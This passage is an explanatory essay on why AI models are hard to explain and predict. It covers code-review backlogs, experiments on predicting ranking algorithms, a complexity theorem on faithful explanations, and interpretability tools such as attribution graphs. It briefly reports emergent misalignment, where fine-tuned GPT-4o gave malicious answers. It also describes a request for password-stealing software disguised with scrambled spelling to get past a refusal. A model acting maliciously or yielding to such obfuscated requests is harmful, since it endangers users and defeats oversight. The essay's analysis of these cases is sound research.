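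The puzzle has only three variables (people entering, people leaving and people inside), so a limit of four can't explain the errors. The errors persisted in further experiments with fewer data points, other ways of showing the data, familiar settings and a reward for correct answers. They reflect a separate weakness, which strong technical training doesn't reliably prevent.

Delays cause another kind of error. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, had people manage stocks of beer in a simulated supply chain where orders took time to arrive. The players produced large swings in orders and stock. They tended to forget what they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered more.

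Suppose a shop sells 10 crates a week, its manager wants to keep 100 in stock, and orders take three weeks to arrive. An accident destroys 20 crates. Each week the manager sees that the shop is still 20 crates short and orders 20 more than usual. By the time the first of these larger orders arrives, the manager has ordered 60 extra crates to fill a gap of 20, and the stock will climb to 140. The manager will then order too little, causing another shortage.

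Most of Sterman's players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. The same mistake would be easy to make with the bridge forecasts that overshot further at each retraining. Someone who saw only the errors might conclude that drivers had become unpredictable and retrain even more often.

### Reading the parameters

A developer can print out every parameter of a neural network, but reading them all is another matter. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate how long it would take. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and the average word has 4.6 letters. A person who read day and night for a year would get through

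238 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 125 million words

At 8 bits per letter, a year of nonstop reading comes to about 4.6 billion bits, which Suzuki and Wang round to roughly 4 billion. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Reading it nonstop would take seven years by their figure, or about six at 4.6 billion bits a year.

How long a model takes to read depends on how one writes down its parameters. A 4-bit parameter has 16 possible values, so one could write each parameter as a single letter from A to P. A model with 7 billion parameters would then be 7 billion letters long and take about 12 years to read. A model of this size is very small by the standards of 2026, and 4 bits per parameter is a coarse way of storing it.

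Remembering the parameters would be harder still. The record for reciting pi from memory is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model contains about 120,000 times as many bits. Suzuki and Wang use these figures to support a proof about how short a completely faithful explanation of an AI system can be.

The calculation rules out only the most literal kind of understanding. Somebody who spent seven years reading parameters would probably understand the model no better than before. A shorter description would help more, if it covered the behaviour the developer is worried about.

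### Reviewing code that AI systems write

Ordinary code is much easier to read than parameters, because programmers write it partly for other people. But AI systems now produce code faster than people can check it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level.

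Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. At eight words a line and ordinary reading speed, a day's code would take about two and a half hours to read. Checking it would take longer, because the reviewer has to work out what each part does and how it affects the rest. At 300 lines an hour, checking would take 15 hours, so an engineer could still read all of the day's code but could not check all of it carefully.

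The unchecked code would then accumulate like shoppers in the department store. If the engineer can check 2,400 lines in a working day, the backlog grows by 2,100 lines a day. Cutting the output by a third, from 4,500 lines to 3,000, would still add 600 lines a day to the backlog. The backlog would shrink only if the output fell below 2,400 lines a day.

These speeds are invented, and Anthropic's figures measure the amount of code, not its usefulness or how much of it anyone has read. Some of the code may be tests or routine changes that need little attention. Still, a team that produces 45 times as much code per person has to check much of it less closely, divide it into parts that don't need close reading, or have other programs, including AI systems, do some of the checking.

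Developers can also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. In a 2025 trial by Becker and others at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. Their misjudgement is more relevant, because they were experts in the code and still could not tell from experience whether AI was saving them time.

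Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic tested understanding more directly in 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. However, an experienced reviewer who already knows the library might lose much less.

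Experienced reviewers rely on chunks they built up while writing and repairing code. Engineers who write little of the code themselves may have fewer chunks for a new system and so take longer to check each part. There is no direct evidence yet of how large this effect is over several years.

### Predicting an algorithm without knowing its parts

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that, despite these limits, people can often predict the behaviour of a system with billions of parts, because a program's complexity is different from the complexity of its behaviour. A neural network that tells cats from dogs may have millions of parameters, but anyone who can tell cats from dogs can predict its answer to a clear photograph.

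One proposal is that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if the idea behind it meets three conditions. The idea must be available, meaning that it comes readily to mind; compact, meaning that people can treat it as a single concept; and aligned, which here means only that the algorithm applies the concept the same way the person does. Compactness is Miller's chunking applied to an algorithm's behaviour. For example, people can group likes, replies and reposts as "engagement", but they have no familiar concept that covers likes, commas and the time of day.

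To test this, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms that rank political posts from the social network X, and sorted them by which conditions each one met. They registered their hypothesis before running the experiment. These six algorithms show the range.

| The algorithm puts first | How it works | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Simple count | None |
| Extremely toxic posts | Neural network | None |
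| Well-written posts | Ratings by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Posts whose punctuation is mostly commas | Simple count | Available |
| Posts with a high value of likes minus 20 times reposts, divided by views | Short formula | Compact |
| Posts with the most likes, after random changes to the counts | Count plus noise | Aligned |

Each of the 1,250 participants, recruited online in the United States, was assigned one algorithm, so about 50 people tried each. They looked at a set of posts ranked by the algorithm, with no explanation of its rule. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. In a practice round they were told after each prediction whether it was right, but not in the final round.

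For the five algorithms that met all three conditions, participants were right 85% of the time on average. For the other 20, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even on the hardest of the five, they were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% on the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no statistically significant difference.

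Three of the five algorithms that people could predict relied on large neural networks, but people failed to predict a rule that only counted commas. This is good evidence that the number of parts in a system doesn't determine whether people can predict it. It also counts against the idea that developers should always prefer simple programs if they want users to understand them.

Participants who could describe the rule correctly were right 97.5% of the time, so the hard part was finding it. With the predictable algorithms, 61% found the rule or came close, compared with fewer than 1% with the others. Those who failed usually fell back on something familiar, much as Halford had warned. Even when the algorithm did not use likes, replies or views, 44% of participants thought it did. Some added one factor after another as their predictions failed, and ended up with a list too vague to prove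 wrong.

### From predicting a feed to anticipating failures

Users mostly want to know what an algorithm normally does, but developers also need to know when it will go wrong, and the experiment helps much less with that. Suppose a model that removes toxic posts agrees with a human moderator on 999 posts out of 1,000. If the moderator predicts the model's decisions by asking "Is this post toxic?", the predictions will be right 99.9% of the time but wrong for every one of the model's mistakes, because the familiar concept predicts the model's decisions only when the model follows it.

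Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting errors often requires knowledge of an algorithm's internals, and that their theory would need changes to cover this. Their example is someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. A casual user can get by knowing that the site hides inappropriate posts, but this person needs to know exactly which posts the site counts as inappropriate.

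The experiment's questions also avoided the difficult cases. They paired a post that the algorithm had ranked very high with one it had ranked very low. Participants never had to predict the algorithm's choice between two similar posts, where small differences in how people and algorithms apply a concept matter most.

Some participants also did well with the wrong idea of how an algorithm worked. In these posts, ranking by good writing and ranking by lack of toxicity gave the same answer for 85% of pairs, so someone who thought the algorithm preferred polite posts could predict the writing-quality algorithm quite well. One participant scored 87% on the formula with likes, reposts and views by always choosing the shorter post. Such a rule would stop working once the posts changed. A developer's theory of a model could likewise pass every test before release and fail when people use the model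 differently.

Developers have advantages over these participants, who had about 20 minutes and could not choose the posts. A developer can run a model on millions of inputs, change one word at a time and look for cases that contradict a theory. When a system has one narrow job, the developer can also usefully check it against a familiar concept. For example, if a model detects toxic posts, every case where it disagrees with the ordinary concept of toxicity is worth investigating.

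A general-purpose chatbot is harder to understand because it does thousands of different jobs and no single concept covers them all. Popowski and colleagues tested only ranking algorithms and found no clear point at which a combination of concepts becomes too much to follow. Emergent misalignment shows how a reasonable idea of a model can fail. Someone who thought of GPT-4o as a helpful assistant, and thought the extra training taught it to code badly, would not have expected malicious answers to questions about other subjects. The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found describes this failure briefly and in familiar terms, but they had to look inside the model to find it.

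## Mathematical limits on explaining and predicting a model

The "toxic persona" is a short explanation of one kind of failure. An explanation of everything a model does would be much longer, and Suzuki and Wang have proved a minimum length for it. The minimum depends on the complexity of the model's task, as measured by a standard idea from the theory of computation.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. The string 01 repeated a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it, so its complexity is low. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a much shorter program, because there are too few short programs to produce every possible record. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10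 bits. So fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns an input x into an output y. If y is a copy of x, C(y|x) is tiny, however long x is. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language into another.

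No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software can show that a string is simple, but its failure to compress a string doesn't show that the string is complex.

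### The theorem

Suzuki and Wang prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex, which means that the correct outputs have a high conditional complexity.
- The model performs well, which means that it gives the correct outputs a high probability.
- People can interpret the explanation of the model.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. A model's code and parameters meet this standard. Interpretability is hard to define, so they use only a minimum requirement, that the explanation must be short enough to read.

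For every input and output, they show that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The logarithms are to base 2, and the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input and y is an output.
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y, so −log Q(y|x) is its loss in bits.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, and |e| is its length in characters.
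- L is the largest number of bits needed to store one character, which is 7 for plain English text.
- C(y|x) is the conditional complexity of the output.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints y. A computer with the explanation can calculate the probability of every output. It then divides the line from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each output and each as wide as that output's probability, and identifies y by a binary fraction inside its section. A section of width 1/8 takes about three binary digits. In general, the number of digits is at most −log Q(y|x) + 4. The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoder form a program that prints y, so the shortest program for y can't be longer than this one. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends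 and the digits begin.

Suppose that a correct answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the explanation takes up 1,000 bits, or about 143 characters. Ignoring c,

−log Q(y|x) ≥ 10,000 − 1,000 − 2 log(1,001) ≈ 8,980

so the model gives that answer a probability of at most 2^−8,980. To make a loss of 100 bits possible, the explanation would have to be at least 9,870 bits long.

Ignoring c makes the limit look stricter than it is, because c is negative. If c were −9,000, for example, the inequality would set no minimum loss in this case. The value of c depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets the explanation. It stays the same as outputs grow, so it matters less for long outputs.

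### What the theorem rules out

An explanation of 9,870 bits is only about 1,410 characters, which most people could read in a minute or two. The theorem never requires a long explanation for a short answer, because a program can always print an answer by containing a copy of it. The limit becomes serious only for an explanation of the whole model, where its answers to many questions are treated as one long output.

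Suppose a model has memorised a directory of a million random ten-digit phone numbers and always gives the right one. A completely faithful explanation of the model has to contain the directory in some form. Each number carries about 33 bits and the loss is close to zero, so the explanation needs about 33 million bits, which would take three days of nonstop reading. But a developer may need to know only that the model looks names up in a memorised directory. The theorem does not apply to that shorter explanation, because it leaves out the numbers and so is not completely faithful.

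Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but their inequality does restrict those that give their own probabilities for a model's outputs. Such an explanation is itself a small model with a short, complete description, so it cannot predict complex outputs in detail as well as a good large model can. The restriction is much weaker if the explanation predicts only a summary, such as whether each answer is harmful, because a yes-or-no summary adds at most about one bit of complexity per question, while a full answer may add thousands.

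High complexity also doesn't always rule out a short, completely faithful explanation. If the correct output is a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, its complexity is almost certainly close to 10,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence a probability of 2^−10,000, and the sentence "each toss has a 50% chance of heads, whatever came before" describes that model completely. The model's loss of 10,000 bits is enough to satisfy the inequality, however short the explanation is. Language is partly like this, because a writer can word the same answer in many ways. A long explanation is necessary only when a good model predicts something that no short program could, such as the phone numbers.

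Suzuki and Wang prove that complexity can exceed this unavoidable randomness by any amount, but their example is a single fixed string that no short program can print. Nobody can calculate the excess for ordinary language. Suzuki and Wang suggest it is large, because no program wrote text well until developers built very large models. That history makes the suggestion plausible but doesn't prove it, since a short program that works could exist without anyone having found it.

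They conclude that rules for AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This seems right for large language models. Explanations are still worth asking for, though, since someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan is not asking for the probability of every possible output.

### Computational irreducibility

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. As with the Game of Life, someone who has a short, exact rule may still have to run it to find out what happens. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a given number of steps with much less work than going through every step. A clock is reducible. If it shows 12 now, the hour it will show in a million hours is the remainder when a million is divided by 12, which is 4.

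In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that irreducibility will always prevent AI from answering every scientific question, but that every irreducible system has endless "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with little work, and that science mostly studies these. He illustrates this with a neural network of about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples to continue the patterns of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by one fixed rule. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple, but often only roughly right elsewhere. This is weak evidence of irreducibility, since a small network can miss a shortcut that exists.

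In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that scientists rarely need exact predictions. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which every cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block one value, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks exactly without using the individual cells.

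Israeli and Goldenfeld's clearest success was with rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. They divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as full only if all its cells were 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, which need seven the step before, and those need nine. So after three steps, a block is full exactly when it and both its neighbours were full at the start. The blocks therefore follow a much simpler rule, number 128, under which any stretch of full blocks shrinks steadily from its ends. The fine detail still looks random, but it is easy to predict when the last full block will disappear.

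Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether finding them would just take more computing power. The 240 successes are limited evidence that irreducible rules can be made predictable, because a coarse-grained version can be about as complex as the original, and nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one they knew to be irreducible, since it can carry out any computation. From its one predictable version, an observer can learn only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first step.

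In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale, because rules at large scales tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. They also point out that irreducibility is somewhat loosely defined, since it isn't always clear how to compare the work that different kinds of computer do.

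Irreducibility is only a minor obstacle when a developer wants to know how a language model responds to a single prompt, because the developer can run the model and see. It is harder to know what the model will do with prompts that nobody has tried. The results on cellular automata are a reason to look for summary variables that make this possible, but the predictable variables may not be the ones a developer cares about, just as the fact about 01010 is exact but useless for most purposes.

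### The law of requisite variety

A developer who cannot predict a system in detail may still be able to control it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) set out a minimum requirement for control, called the law of requisite variety, where "variety" is the number of different states something can take.

Suppose the weather would leave a room at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and a controller can heat it by 10 degrees, cool it by 10 degrees or do nothing. The table gives the resulting temperature.

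| Temperature without control | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

With all three responses, the controller can keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather. Without cooling, the best it can do is to limit the room to two temperatures, 20 and 30. If it has only one response, the room will have three. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

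Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a controller needs different responses because reacting in the same way to two different disturbances gives two different results. Buffering reduces the number of responses needed, as when thick walls stop some changes in the weather from reaching a room. However, having enough responses doesn't guarantee control, since three strengths of heating would not cool a hot room.

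Under the law, the number of responses a controller needs depends on how many different responses the prompts require, not on how many prompts there are. A language model is therefore not necessarily uncontrollable just because it can receive far more prompts than any person or program has responses. A filter that stops harmful answers needs only two responses, to release an answer or to block it. The filter's main difficulty is telling which answers are harmful, and the law leaves this out by assuming that the controller sees each disturbance and knows its effect.

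The law also assumes that any one response gives different results for different disturbances, as in each column of the table, but this isn't true of some responses. For example, an operator who can switch a model off can stop every harmful answer with that single response, whatever the prompt, although it stops the useful answers too.

### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

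Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim than Suzuki and Wang. The argument starts from expert systems, 1980s programs that applied if-then rules engineers had written after interviewing experts. Cheng reasons that if people could fully explain a language model, they could write its behaviour as a set of readable rules, which would be an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can exist, and whatever makes language models better must be what rules can't capture.

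The comparison with expert systems is mistaken. The rule sets people managed to write in the 1980s were weaker than today's models, but other rule sets need not be. A model's own arithmetic, written out as "multiply this number by that one, then add", is a set of rules that matches the model exactly. It is too long for anyone to take in, and the theorem of Suzuki and Wang is also about length. Cheng cites a similar theorem, under which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. That supports a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but it doesn't show that the failures occur where the model is most valuable.

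The network that learned modular addition is a counterexample. Its valuable ability was getting new sums right, and Nanda and colleagues explained how it did so. The parts of a model that nobody can explain may also be things of no value, such as memorised errors.

Cheng also argues that skills resist explanation because their variables all depend on each other. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut, and each of these depends on the others. Such relations are hard to capture in if-then rules, but equations handle them well, and people can read equations. The right equations for a butcher's skill may be extremely hard to find, but that doesn't mean none exist.

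Cheng also argues that a language model could never explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a system from fully describing itself. But the theorem concerns which statements about numbers a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from printing its own code, as programmers have often shown. Cheng adds that if a larger model were used to explain a smaller one, somebody would then have to explain the larger one. But people could test the larger model's explanation against the smaller model's behaviour without knowing how the larger one produced it.

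Cheng is right that engineers turned to training largely because they couldn't write rules in advance for many valuable abilities, such as conversation. Researchers may still be able to explain such an ability by examining a network that has learned it. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful for finding the most dangerous blind spots.

### Whether a computer can match the brain

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2023, set out the steps behind their claim that general AI is mathematically impossible. In simplified form, the argument has five premises:

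1. A general AI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

They conclude that nobody will ever build a general AI, or even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. They compare building one to building a perpetual motion machine.

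The third premise conflates generating realistic behavior with predicting specific behavior. A program can generate a realistic storm without predicting the weather on a particular day next month. Similarly, a machine could behave as intelligently as people do without predicting what any particular brain will do next.

Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth premise partly by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who tried to model complex systems and concluded that it could not be done. Such failures are some evidence of difficulty, but computer scientists had similar grounds for the hardness conjectures that AI systems disproved in October 2026. The claim that perpetual motion is impossible has a much firmer basis because it follows from well-tested laws of physics.

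Progress since 2023 counts most heavily against the second premise. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that AI had succeeded in narrow areas such as translation and image recognition, but they titled one chapter "Why machines will not master human language". Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, write software and prove new theorems. Developers achieved this by training networks on text and rewards, without having to emulate the brain or first write equations for how people do these things.

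Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these are still separate skills, and that moral judgement or dealing with other people requires an emulation. They argue, for instance, that nobody can collect a representative sample of human conversations or moral choices to train a network on. But that argument also applied to ordinary conversation, where training has worked far better than they expected. To defend their claim of impossibility, they would need to identify an ability that no amount of training could produce and give the mathematical reason.

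## Tools that break a model into parts people can inspect

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does by examining its activations and weights. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, it is a search for coarse-grained variables. Researchers knew to look for the state of the board in Othello-GPT and the taxi's position in the Manhattan taxi network. Nobody has a list of the variables to look for in a language model, so researchers need a way to find candidates and then a way to test whether the model uses them.

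### Why single neurons are poor units

Neurons are the obvious parts to inspect because they are already separate units, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

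In the simplest case, a network compresses two features, x₁ and x₂, into one number, h = x₁ − x₂. It recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, at 0.8, the outputs are correctly 0.8 and 0. If only x₂ is present, at 0.5, they are correctly 0 and 0.5. The method fails only when both are present. With the same values, h is 0.3, so the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one of every 10,000 inputs on average.

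Two numbers can hold five features if the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, and a reading along either of the other two gives about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. If the first feature points along the first number's axis, that number is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 as each of the five features is activated in turn, so someone who watched only that number would conclude that it responded to every feature.

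When the features in these experiments were common, the networks represented the most important ones and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how much of this carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

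### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers should look for the directions and not the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations at every token. These lists of numbers are all that the autoencoder receives.
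2. An encoder turns each list into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, to reconstruct the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder, but not the language model.

A simple version of the loss is

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

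where each direction has length 1 and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The second term is what separates the features. In the pentagon, the second feature at full strength produces the activations 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could reconstruct these from the two original axes, with strengths that add up to 1.26, or from the feature's own direction, with a strength of 1. The second way costs less, so training favours it.

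The loss has no term for what a feature means, so researchers work that out by reading the passages in which the feature is most active, or by having another AI model read them. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part of the activations that it misses has no label.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing those links on a single prompt.

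A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, whose neurons process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace the feed-forward layers. It learns to predict their outputs from their inputs, again with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

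Swapping the neurons for these features gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, and at each layer they add back whatever the transcoder missed. The corrected version gives exactly the original output for that prompt. It is also much simpler to analyse, because the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts, where

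contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

An attribution graph is a diagram of this sum. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likely output tokens and "error nodes", which hold what the transcoder did not reproduce, and its arrows are the contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the nodes with little influence on the output. The researchers compared several levels of pruning for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features and tokens account for.

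| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 nodes are far more than the roughly four variables people can relate at once, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. This loses more detail.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

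The graph showed both a two-step path and a direct one. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and together these led to "Austin". The direct path went from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

A graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This resembles the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board and is good evidence that "which state" is a variable the model uses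 on this prompt.

In another example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That estimate is the judgement of the people who built the tool, on prompts they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a random sample of users' prompts.

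### What the graphs leave out

The biggest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so researchers can't trace the computation back past them. Ameisen and colleagues call this unexplained part "dark matter". In one test, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. This failure is a problem because attackers use unusual prompts.

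The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". In another example, Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and picked the option with 1945. The graph showed a feature marking that option as the answer, but not how the model identified it as correct.

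A third problem is that the replacement model may reach the same output through different steps. On one prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers of the original model. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single early step, which made the graph easier to read but less accurate if the features do reinforce each other in the original. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers.

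Each graph also covers only one prompt. A developer would prefer a single diagram of the whole model, built from the fixed connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why this is hard. Overlapping directions create connections that serve no purpose, just as each corner of the pentagon gives a reading of 0.31 for its neighbour. Most of these connections drop out on a single prompt, because most features are inactive, but they all remain in a diagram of the whole model.

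### Training a network to be simpler

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to separate. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

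The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. A second neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit does the task almost perfectly on its own, and removing it from the full model severely harms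 the model's performance on the task.

A more revealing circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting brackets, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length averages 0.1. A nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens also averages 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label, because the researchers correctly predicted failures on inputs they had not yet tried.

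Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, for both training and use. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the model more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect better techniques to reduce some of the inefficiency, but doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

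They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to understand an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of using the other mark rose sharply. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

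A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined. Its test models were also small, so the results don't show whether the method will scale.

### What laboratories use in 2026

Several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for public models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, describes versions for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Both models are very small by current standards, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters.

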